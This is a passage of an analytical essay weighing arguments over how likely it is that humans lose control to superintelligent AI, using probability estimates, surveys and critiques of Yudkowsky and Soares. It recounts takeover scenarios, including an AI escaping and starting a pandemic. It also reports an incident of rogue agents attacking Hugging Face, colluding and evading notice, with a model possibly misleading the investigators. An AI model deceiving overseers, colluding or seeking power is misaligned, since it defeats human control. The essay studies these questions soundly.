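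This seems the hardest of Omar's four premises to justify at a probability of 0.995. The danger depends on which goals training is likely to produce, even if perhaps almost all possible goals would be deadly. Almost all possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet a trained language model hardly ever writes gibberish. To reach near-certainty, Omar would have to show that training can't pick out tolerable goals in a similar way. The possibility of pretence shows only that training might fail to pick them out.

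### Winning a conflict

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The machine could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons nobody has thought of. Much of their book is a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its makers, starts a pandemic and ends by covering the earth with power plants.

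Kraus thinks intelligence is different from power. He notes that each obstacle Sable gets past is a place where people could have stopped it. AI companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could check a system's memory and messages for signs of malice. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, billions of other capable AI agents may exist, and some of them might resist it.

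Grace argues that humans owe their power mostly to sharing what they know. In her example, a Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American of this century can order drinks from across the oceans. The project that built the first atomic bomb took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might likewise speed up research without outdoing everybody else combined.

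Harms accepts that humans needed ambition, teamwork and money as well as intelligence to build the atomic bomb and conquer the earth, but he sees no reason why an AI would lack these. It could earn money, make friends and run as many copies of itself as it had computers for. AI systems might not need to fight, because they could also win by outcompeting humans economically or persuading them to hand over control. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can't count on friendly AI agents to defend us, because humans wouldn't know how to steer those agents either, and the agents might collude against us.

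The attack on Hugging Face gives this reply some support. InfoQ describes agents that found a way to coordinate and pursue goals none could have achieved alone. One agent became an important organiser. METR examined the records of 30 agents and found that nine had received work that could be traced to it, directly or through other agents. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. This is worrying for anyone who relies on AI agents to keep each other in check, so it supports the weak reading. But these agents worked for one company and faced the same kind of test. We can infer little from their cooperation about whether systems built by rival companies would join forces against humanity, so it is only slight evidence for the strong reading.

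This premise is more certain the further the AI is ahead of humans. Yudkowsky and Soares mean a superintelligence smarter than humanity collectively. Ruth is already 99% sure that such a system would succeed if it were determined to take control. But a system could outperform the best humans at nearly all mental tasks and still be no match for humanity as a whole. The premise is much less certain for that kind of system, and if one tried to take control and failed, people would have a warning.

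### Warnings before the point of no return

Omar's last premise is that any such warning will fail to save us. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat MIRI's point that developers can test their methods only before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, but the methods must work on the first try once it is. Similarly, engineers can test a spacecraft only on Earth, and they may discover a fault when it is already near Mars. Slow progress wouldn't remove the difficulty. The book's online supplement gives the example of people raising dragons, who gain little from the dragons growing up slowly if the grown dragons then decide to roast them.

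Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between AI that can't resist human control and AI that can. They compare AI to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anybody to simply switch off but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a stage at which they can resist control only in some circumstances, giving people a chance to find and fix problems. They say OpenAI made its language models dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and correcting them. This record is evidence against the claim that developers can't improve AI by trial and error, though GPT-5 was never in a position to defeat its makers.

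Kraus objects that the story of Sable depends on remarkable carelessness. In the story, the company does no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulations, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. He also thinks people might use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60% chance that people would notice a misaligned AI and shut it down in time, and he cites the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl.

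Harms thinks 60% is far too high. The AI would have to be frightening, and people would have to notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step had an 80% chance, the chance of all five would be only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. Even after Chernobyl, countries kept running nuclear power plants. Governments frightened by an AI disaster might shut down civilian research and then race each other to build a superintelligence for military use.

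Yudkowsky is also sceptical about using AI to solve alignment, because somebody would have to check whether its proposals were right. He points out that for about ten years people have been unable to agree whether he or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is right about the problem, though both are honest. An AI's proposals could be harder to judge, because the AI might be lying.

The Hugging Face incident contains evidence for both sides. For two months, nobody realised what the agents were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI then limited METR's inquiry to the week of the attack. The investigators had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said the model's analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning,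 and the investigators weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

But a warning did come while the agents were still far too weak to take over the world. OpenAI says it has slowed some of its research and improved its security and monitoring. A bipartisan bill in Congress would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who isn't sure "that we will get another warning shot before it's too late". Her doubt is frightening, but it is far from certainty that no warning will come. The slow discovery supports the weak reading, because it shows that safeguards can fail for months. The evidence for the strong reading is mixed, because people missed the early signs but corrected some of the problems once they saw them. Omar has to expect that such corrections will almost certainly fall short.

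### What the estimates multiply to

Carlsmith divides the route to catastrophe into more steps than Omar does. The table gives Carlsmith's 2021 credence for each step, assuming the earlier steps are true. All the credences concern the period up to 2070.

| Step | Credence |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, powerful AI systems that plan and understand what power over humans would do for them. | 65% |
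| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use. | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do enormous harm, say over a trillion dollars' worth. | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value of humanity's future. | 95% |

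The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His original estimate is not directly comparable with Omar's 98%, because its first two steps are about whether people will be able to build such systems and will want to, whereas the strong reading assumes they do build them. Without those two steps, the remaining probabilities multiply to about 10%. Someone who has come to regard the two steps as settled since 2021 would therefore double Carlsmith's original estimate without becoming more pessimistic about what such systems would do.

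His third step is close to the claim that alignment is hard. If we grant that step as well, the chance that humanity permanently loses power is 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26. So in 2021 Carlsmith's credences implied that humans would probably keep power even if aligned systems turned out to be much harder to build than dangerous ones. His 0.10 was a little lower than Ruth's 15%, and even the 0.26 was far below Omar's 98%.

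Bentham's Bulldog starts from five ways in which disaster might be avoided. He gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he gives a 70% chance that ordinary training will prevent catastrophic misalignment. If that fails, he gives a 70% chance that researchers will solve alignment by other methods. If they don't, he gives the 60% chance that people will shut the AI down in time, and finally a 20% chance that it couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five fail is

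0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026.

He considers this 2.6% appalling, and much greater than his reader's chance of dying in a car accident. To compare it with the strong reading, we can suppose that somebody builds the agents and that researchers find no better methods. With his other numbers unchanged, the chance of disaster is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.10. If we also suppose that ordinary training has failed, it is 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. These figures are close to Carlsmith's 0.10 and 0.26, though the agreement is partly luck, because he and Carlsmith divide up the problem differently.

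The next table shows how confident somebody would have to be in each of five steps to reach a high total.

| Credence in each of five conditional steps | Credence that all five are true |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 |

Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If the only route to that outcome had five steps, Yudkowsky would need an average credence of about 0.999 in each.

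### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks this way of calculating is unreliable and calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy". In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won. Yudkowsky identifies three common mistakes: people don't revise their later estimates enough after supposing that the earlier steps are true, they forget that an outcome can come about in other ways, and they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so adding more stages lowers the final probability.

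Harms shows that the same method can also make disaster look likely. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive it in each of those years. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think a 99% chance of survival is a reasonable guess for that year and for every other year. Multiplying those guesses gives 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance of disaster. Harms's own objection to Bentham's Bulldog's 60% figure has a similar weakness, since it multiplies five guesses of 80%.

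The failure to revise later estimates can make a large difference. Suppose Nadia thinks it equally likely that alignment is hard, in which case each of Omar's premises has a 95% chance of being true, and that it is easy, in which case each has a 30% chance. Her credence in any one premise is then 0.625. If she carelessly multiplied this figure four times, she would get 0.15. But if the first premise is true, alignment is probably hard, so on that supposition her credence in the second should rise from 0.625 to about 0.79. The correct total is

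0.5 × 0.95⁴ + 0.5 × 0.30⁴ ≈ 0.41.

Nadia's careless answer was too low by more than half. Bentham's Bulldog says his estimates take account of the earlier stages, but Harms suspects they don't do so fully, because some of his reasons for optimism appear at more than one stage. If so, 2.6% is probably too low. But correcting the mistake still leaves Nadia well below 0.95. Even if she became certain that alignment was hard, her credence would be only 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

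Other routes to disaster raise the total further. Harms mentions people who use an obedient superintelligence to do something terrible, and humans who gradually lose power because they can't compete. Carlsmith also says his estimate is a lower bound because his premises don't cover every route. Misuse matters less to the strong reading than to the overall danger, because a dictator who uses an obedient AI to kill millions has not lost control of it. Gradual loss of power does count as loss of control, and it requires no conflict, so it could happen even if Omar's third premise were false.

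To see how much the other routes would have to add, suppose Omar has a credence of 0.8 in each of his four premises. The main route then has a probability of 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. To reach a total of 0.95, the other routes would have to bring about loss of control in

(0.95 − 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.92

of the remaining cases. About a third of those are cases in which training gave the system the goals its makers intended. Omar would have to be nearly as pessimistic about them as about the rest, and his four premises give him no reason to be.

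Harms would rather replace the five stages with two: people might not build a superintelligence, and if they do, it might be fine. This avoids the bias of having many stages, but Carlsmith warns that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to be true. However many stages they use, anybody who is 95% sure of disaster if people build a superintelligence must believe that all the ways it might be fine, including good luck in training and an early warning, have a combined chance of at most 5%.

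So the reply is a good reason to distrust very low estimates, but it doesn't supply the evidence needed for very high ones. Harms himself concludes from it only that anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5%, supposing that somebody builds a superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. Ruth can agree with that, because her own figure is 15%.

Harms is much more pessimistic than that minimum requires, but he thinks a non-expert who comes away from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as pessimistic as its authors has probably made a mistake. Their confidence, and his, came from years of looking for solutions and finding none. That failure is good evidence that a theory that guarantees alignment is hard to find, but weaker evidence that developers without one will almost never produce an AI with tolerable goals by trial and error.

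## Which reading can be held fixed

Omar could stop defending his premises and answer as Moore did. He might say that he is surer of disaster than of anything his critics have offered, and that the four premises were only his attempt to explain something he already knew. Ruth might say the same about the risk. Whether they are right to do so depends on the five tests. The belief should be more certain than the opposing premises taken together, and it should not rest on a contested argument. It should also survive reflection, not be widely denied by informed people, and concern a particular matter.

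### Four strengths of "serious risk"

The weakest version of Ruth's claim is that nobody can rule out the danger. To refute it, a critic would have to prove that humans will keep control of something nobody has built yet. No one has come close to proving this, so Ruth needs little argument to defend this version.

The next version puts the chance of losing control at 1% or more, so a critic has to justify more than 99% confidence in a good outcome. Ruth can answer that nobody has a reliable way to check a superintelligence's goals. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is well placed to know the state of the research. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he admitted in September 2026 that the field still has no plan for aligning a superintelligence and may not be on course to find one. Ruth still needs an argument to get from "nobody can check"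 to "at least 1%", but it is a short one, and anyone who rejects it has to explain where the extra confidence comes from.

At 10%, the critic's job is much easier, and Ruth has to reply that tests may miss bad goals or that corrections may come too late. She may well be right, but at this strength her claim depends on one of these replies, and researchers dispute both.

The last version, that the risk is more than anyone should accept, also depends on a disputed moral judgement about gains and losses, and the word "anyone" makes the claim sweeping.

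If Ruth's claim that "building such agents is risky" means that present evidence doesn't justify confidence in safety, one superintelligence that turned out well would not refute it. Omar's forecast covers every superintelligence that anyone might build before solving alignment, in any country and by any method. His "almost certainly" allows for a rare exception, but not for a whole family of designs that turn out tolerably.

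### What the surveys measure

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of those invited replied, which left 1,580 researchers after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes that wording from the 2023 survey, in which the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

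The answers varied widely. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". But a researcher who answered 10% may have meant a 10% chance that people survive but become powerless.

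This question doesn't measure Ruth's claim exactly, because it isn't conditional on somebody building superintelligence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it and a 10% chance of disaster if they do. She would answer 5% (0.5 × 0.10) and seem to reject the 10% minimum, although she accepts it. Another researcher might answer 10% because he fears terrorists will use AI to design a virus, even though he gives loss of control almost no chance.

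Another AI Impacts question comes closer. In the wording that Mantic (2024) reproduces, researchers divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", that might follow from machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Doubts about whether anyone will build such machines should therefore matter less. IFLScience reports that in 2023 only 38% of researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 10%, while between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave more than 10% to extinction or severe disempowerment. The first figure may be lower because some researchers don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad, or because they had to divide the total among five outcomes. Either way, nobody should read much into whether an answer falls just above or just below 10%.

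Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking researchers about extinction in this way. Portfolio mentions a study that gives the objection some support. More than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. But people can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. The survey could also understate researchers' concern. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, and everyone answered long before the attack on Hugging Face. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a newer but much smaller survey of 103 researchers, which the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, which is not far from the older result.

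None of these questions measures belief in the strong reading, because none of them mentions unsolved alignment. A researcher who answered 10% could accept the strong reading, as Greta does, if she expected people to solve alignment first. People who have studied the arguments closely, such as Carlsmith and Grace, reject near-certainty, and this is better evidence that informed people deny the strong reading.

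Polls of the public vary even more in what they measure. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said somewhat or very likely, and that 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. "Likely" sounds closer to Omar's view than to Ruth's, but "somewhat likely" could mean 20% to one person and 70% to another. In November 2026, pollsters in Russia asked 1,800 adults whether fears that AI could escape human control were more justified or more exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports that 59% called them justified and 31% exaggerated. That question fits the weak reading, since Ruth and Omar would both answer "justified". Most people in both countries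 accept some version of the danger, but the 31% figure suggests that it is not as obvious to people as the fact that they have hands.

### Experts who are not worried

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. TVW quotes him as saying the biggest danger is centralized control of AI, because AI will shape all the information people get. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises behind views like his from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compares LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. They agree about the present state of the technology and that extinction is unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will gain abilities and whether people could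 recover from failures. The paper found the same pattern across the whole debate, with the two sides rarely differing over current facts.

This helps Ruth, because the modest versions of her claim rest mainly on current facts. LeCun expects gradual development and countermeasures to be enough, and he can expect this without claiming that anyone can check a superintelligence's goals today. But to reject the 1% minimum, he would have to be more than 99% sure of his forecast.

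El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that claims of existential risk have no empirical support. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that machines might improve themselves in a runaway process, and El Louadi points out that sixty years later nobody had observed such a process or lethal misalignment. But nobody could have observed lethal misalignment in a superintelligence, because none existed, so most of his evidence is about whether superintelligence is coming soon. He also says that catastrophic failures of current models have become much rarer every year, which does bear on Ruth's claim, though he wrote this less than eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

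El Louadi also attributes talk of extinction to self-interest. He thinks it distracts people from the economic power of AI companies, which gives the companies a reason to encourage it. This may be true of some executives, but it is a poor explanation of why Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Companies also have at least as strong a motive to believe that their products are safe.

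Some informed people won't give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%, others said the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it. The third group would reject the 10% minimum, and perhaps the 1% minimum too, but they can hardly claim to have ruled out the danger.

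About half of the surveyed researchers gave a figure below 10%, so Ruth can't hold that minimum fixed. She can still believe it, but she has to defend it like any other estimate. A minimum of 1% has far fewer opponents. No more than a quarter of researchers gave a lower figure, and some of them probably doubted that anyone would build superintelligence at all. The agreement also includes people who disagree about other things. Paul Christiano, who has disagreed with Yudkowsky about alignment for a decade, now sees a "meaningful risk" that humans will very soon lose control in a way that is disastrous and permanent, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Still, no one would expect that many people to doubt that Moore had hands, and Ruth owes these dissenters reasons as well as a statement of how sure she is.

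### Losing to a chess engine

Omar's best defence is that people can be certain of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. In his TIME essay, Yudkowsky compares humans in conflict with a superhuman intelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against the program Stockfish. Everyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though the child can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does.

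Chess players can even put a number on this. Their Elo ratings turn a difference in strength, D, into the weaker player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)).

If an amateur is rated 1500 and the engine 3500, D is 2000 and the amateur's expected score is about 0.00001, or roughly one point in a hundred thousand games.

The chess analogy is a good reply to people who reject the danger because no detailed story about it sounds likely. Kraus showed that humans could have stopped Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, at many points. But finding ways to stop the AI in one story doesn't show that humans could stop a smarter-than-human AI, just as a child who finds the answer to one line of play has not found a way to beat the chess engine Stockfish.

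The chess comparison has limits even as a claim about who wins. Chess players start with equal pieces. If the engine has only its king and the amateur has a king and a rook, the amateur can almost always force a win with a beginner's method, however well the engine calculates. In a conflict with a superintelligence, humans would start out controlling all the power stations and computers. A superintelligence far enough ahead might overcome that disadvantage, and Ruth already accepts that it would.

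It is harder to tell whether there would be a conflict. In chess, the rules make the engine the amateur's opponent. Suppose instead that its makers had trained it by a process they didn't understand, and nobody knew whether it would play to win, to draw or to keep the game interesting. It would be just as strong, but the amateur could no longer predict the result. Engines that would easily beat amateurs also help many of them study their own games by showing what they should have played. Ruth gives the conflict a 15% chance, and a 99% chance of being lost if it happens. If she raised the 99% to 99.999%, to match the amateur's certainty of losing at chess, her credence in losing control would rise only from 0.15 × 0.99 ≈ 0.149 to 0.15 × 0.99999 ≈ 0.150.

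Omar might reply that the conflict is predictable in the same way, because a superintelligence would want resources and security whatever its final goal was. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it can predict that it will win in the long run, because it knows that a bet on red wins on only 18 of the wheel's 37 numbers. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how often training produces goals that lead to conflict, so Omar still has to argue for his first two premises. The chess comparison makes his third premise close to obvious, at least for a system far ahead of humanity, but not his conclusion.

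### The results

Reflection is the hardest test to apply. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months but produced little agreement. Omar may remain convinced after every objection he hears, but so do people who think he is badly wrong. The table gives the results for each claim.

| Test | Danger can't be ruled out | At least 1% | At least 10% | More than anyone should accept | Strong reading |
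|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More certain than the opposing premises together | Yes | Yes, on present evidence | Doubtful | Depends on the possible gains | No |
| Does not rest on a contested argument | Yes | Nearly | No | No | No |
| Survives reflection | Yes | Probably | For some people | For some people | For some people |
| Informed people do not widely deny it | Yes | A minority does | No, about half give less | No survey cited here measures it | No |
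| Concerns a particular matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Only the first claim passes every test. The 1% minimum comes close and is probably the strongest claim about superintelligence that anyone can reasonably hold fixed in Moore's way.

### What the safe claims can't do

Ruth can use a minimum estimate of the danger only against arguments that imply the danger is lower than that. A lower minimum is less likely to be wrong, but it conflicts with fewer arguments. "Danger can't be ruled out" is the least likely to be wrong, and it is useful only against somebody who says that disaster is impossible.

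Suppose a critic argues that the danger is negligible, starting from four of LeCun's premises that Koçak and colleagues list:

1. An AI that tries to manipulate people will have to get past their own AI assistants, which will be at least as smart.
2. Those assistants will block it, as a spam filter blocks junk mail.
3. Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough.
4. Breakthroughs in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

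LeCun concludes that the risks are overstated and manageable. The critic goes further and adds a fifth premise, that if the other four are true, the chance of losing control is below 0.1%. If Ruth is 95% sure that the evidence supports a chance of at least 1%, her doubts about the five premises must add up to at least 0.95. She can reject the argument before she knows where it fails, and her confidence gives her a reason to keep looking for the flaw. The fifth premise deserves most of the doubt, because a filter that catches 99% of junk mail still lets one message in a hundred through, and assistants trained by the same methods as the attacker might share its faults.

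A different critic says the danger is 3%. She estimates that if people build a superintelligence, there is a 30% chance that it will have dangerous goals, a 25% chance that nobody will then notice in time, and a 40% chance that it will go on to defeat humanity. The product is 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.03. Ruth can't reject this argument by citing a minimum of 1%, because 3% is above it. She has to say which of the three estimates is too low. The 10% minimum does conflict with the argument, but half the field disputes it, so it has no more authority than the critic's own numbers. If Ruth thinks 3% is already more than anyone should accept, she can agree with the critic's arithmetic and object only if the critic recommends going ahead.

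The strong reading conflicts with both arguments and with a third in which the danger is 60%. It would be by far the most useful claim to hold fixed if Omar could do so.

### A technology without precedent

One could object that even Ruth's modest claims can't be like Moore's, because Moore chose familiar things. People have had a lifetime to correct their beliefs about hands, but nobody has ever met a superintelligence. What seems obvious about one may be as misleading as the solid feel of a brick. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) gives another reason for caution among academic AI researchers, who became averse to speculation after the field got a bad reputation by promising too much. The paper adds that little speculation is needed now, because so many abilities already exist. But we can't infer from those abilities what a superintelligence would want.

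The objection is serious for Omar, who claims to know how an unprecedented event would end. It is much weaker against a claim about the limits of our evidence, because we can know that we lack the evidence to predict an event without having seen it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton made both kinds of statement. He said of the risk, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," and also said, "We should obviously be cautious." He added that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He applied "obviously" to the need for caution and offered the 10% much more tentatively.

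Claims about evidence have their own weakness because they are partly claims about what other people know. "Nobody can check what a superintelligence would aim at" would be false if a single laboratory had a secret method for checking. Hubinger's admission makes this unlikely, at least at Anthropic, and a secret method wouldn't give anyone outside the laboratory a reason to feel safe. A more serious limit is that ignorance supports only the lower versions of Ruth's claim, since we can't tell from ignorance alone whether the chance is 2% or 20%.

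New evidence could unseat any of these claims. The strong reading would be the first to go. Suppose Nadia is undecided between Omar's 98% and Ruth's 15%, and somebody builds a superintelligence with today's methods. It has a real chance to take control and does not. Omar's view gave this result a probability of 0.02 and Ruth's gave it 0.85, so Nadia's credence in Omar's view should fall from 0.50 to

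0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.85) ≈ 0.02.

The same result would be very weak evidence against the claim that the danger is at least 1%. If each such system had a 1% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of 299 good outcomes in a row would be about 5% (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05), so it would take about 300 good outcomes to give strong evidence that the danger is lower. For a minimum of 10%, 29 would be enough. Nobody could responsibly collect this evidence by building superintelligences, because humanity might not recover from the first failure.

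The evidence would have to come from weaker systems, and researchers would have to understand why the results carry over to stronger ones. They could plant secret goals in AI systems and ask a second team to find them. If the second team kept succeeding as the systems became more capable, even when the systems tried to hide their goals, Ruth could no longer say that nobody knows how to check. Engineers trust a new bridge without building 300 copies because they understand steel and have tested their theories on other bridges. If researchers came to understand AI systems that well, Ruth ought to give up the 1% minimum, even if it had once seemed obvious to her.

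## Whether proponents slide from the weak reading to the strong one

Ruth can hold a 1% minimum fixed, or nearly so, but Omar has to argue for his 98%. He could skip that argument without noticing. Suppose the lecturer they both heard asks her audience whether building superintelligence would be dangerous, and nearly every hand goes up. If she then says, "So we agree about what is coming," she has used Ruth's agreement to support Omar's forecast. Critics accuse people who warn about AI of this slide, in which a speaker wins agreement to the weak reading and then draws a conclusion that needs the strong one.

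### The tower and the courtyard

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described the best-known form of the trick in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005) and named it the motte-and-bailey, after a type of medieval castle. The bailey was a courtyard where people wanted to live but which was easy to capture. The motte was a mound with a cramped tower on top that was easier to defend, so people retreated there during an attack and returned to the bailey afterward. Shackel thought some writers similarly assert a bold claim while nobody objects, defend a modest one when somebody does, and return to the bold one after the objector has left.

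The same paper describes a "Troll's Truism", a slightly ambiguous statement that is trivially true on one reading and exciting but false on another. A dishonest speaker could use "Smarter-than-human AI is obviously dangerous" in much the same way, although the weak reading is not trivial and nobody has shown that the strong one is false.

A proponent can slide from the weak reading to the strong one once, through an honest mistake. This is a motte-and-bailey only if the proponent also retreats when someone challenges the strong reading, defending the weak one as if the two were the same.

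So Omar does nothing wrong by saying openly that the risk is serious, that he also thinks disaster is nearly certain, and that he has separate reasons for the second belief. If a critic shakes his confidence in the 98%, he may reply that the risk would be serious even if he were wrong about the number. This is fair as long as he admits that he is now defending less, and doesn't later use the 98% as though he had answered the critic. Duncan Sabien, who defends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, faced the accusation on the Effective Altruism Forum. He denied that his remarks conflicted with the book's position and added that he held that position himself, so he reasserted the bold claim rather than retreating from it.

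People in the same movement can also innocently believe different things. If Ruth makes a modest claim in a newspaper article on Monday and Omar makes a bold one on Tuesday, a reader who thinks of both as "the AI safety people" will think they have changed their position, though neither has. A reader of the newsletter Human Progress did not object to the belief that AI could be dangerous, but complained that some leading figures had gone very quickly from "this might be risky" to calling for extraordinary measures. To show that one of them slid from the weak reading to the strong one, the reader would have to show that the same person did both and had not changed their mind in between. That person might also think that the risk alone justifies the measures.

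### Four ways to slide

Proponents slide most easily from "could" to "would". Suppose a lecturer says that a superintelligence could want more resources, could hide this from its makers, and could copy itself to places they can't reach. Nobody objects, because all of this is possible. Later she explains what we should do "when it escapes". A listener who gives each step a 30% chance, assuming the earlier steps, is right to agree that each could happen, but his credence in all three together is only 0.30³ ≈ 0.03.

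The threshold for "serious" can also rise. A man at a lecture agrees that the risk is serious because he thinks 2% is serious when everybody's life is at stake. The lecturer then asks who would board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, and the man feels that consistency requires him to refuse, even though he never agreed that the risk was one in ten. In the discussion of his MIRI essay on courage, Soares criticizes talk of constraints that might "help mitigate extreme risks" because it lets a speaker pretend the risks are "tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday". He was worried about people who understate the danger, but someone who wanted to exaggerate it could use the same phrase.

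Proponents sometimes drop the condition. Suppose Omar is 98% confident that humans will lose control if they build superintelligence before solving alignment. If he shortens this to "we are going to lose control", he is making a different forecast. If he thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone will build it that early, and no other way of losing control, his credence in the shorter claim should be 0.40 × 0.98 ≈ 0.39, so he should think it is probably false. Yudkowsky's essay for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, omits the condition in places but states it elsewhere ("under present conditions"), so its readers can fill it in, but people who see only the title of his book can't.

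Finally, a claim about disempowerment can turn into a claim about extinction. Aaron Scher of MIRI, for example, summed up the answers to a survey question about both as a chance that AI "kills us all". This can happen without any dishonest motive, because the short phrase is much easier to say than the full question.

A speaker can also slide from the weak reading to the strong one by using a noun in two senses. Matthew Barnett, one of the three founders of Mechanize who criticized the comparison between training and evolution, points out that "superintelligence" could mean a language model a few generations beyond today's or a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical AI with the computing power of a gas giant. Someone might have the language model in mind when arguing that superintelligence is coming soon, and the Jupiter brain when arguing that nobody could resist it. Even if both arguments were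 sound, they would give us no reason to expect an irresistible system soon. Barnett thinks "power-seeking" has the same problem, since a person who takes an honest job to earn money is also seeking a kind of power.

### Barnett's charge

In 1879, the novelist George Eliot published a chapter called "Shadows of the Coming Race". Its narrator, Theophrastus, worries that machines may one day repair and reproduce themselves and replace the human race. His cheerful friend Trost answers that machines depend on people: "When we cease, they cease." Theophrastus asks how he can know that they won't learn to manage without people.

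In 2025, a reader posted the chapter on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write, and remarked how well it had anticipated modern "AI doomerism". Barnett replied that this was a problem for the modern version. If people could foresee the main worry in 1879, it can't depend much on how engineers train AI systems today, yet some people who expect disaster say their reasons are technical. He then explicitly made the charge of motte-and-bailey. He accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous, as contact with aliens or large-scale human cloning could be, and said that this claim needs little evidence, but that the claim that disaster is likely needs much more.

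Probability theory shows how much more. Barnett imagines someone who reaches a 5% credence in disaster using only the kind of reasoning available in the nineteenth century, and who later rises to 95% after watching modern AI develop. Her odds go from 19 to 1 against disaster to 19 to 1 in favour of it. To justify this, the new evidence would have to be

19 × 19 = 361

times as likely to appear if disaster is coming as if it isn't. For comparison, someone who moves from 1% to 10% needs evidence that is only 11 times as likely. Barnett thinks a person who had made the larger jump could honestly say that modern AI was the main source of her pessimism. His complaint is about people who were already at 95% for abstract reasons and who argue about technical details as though those details had persuaded them.

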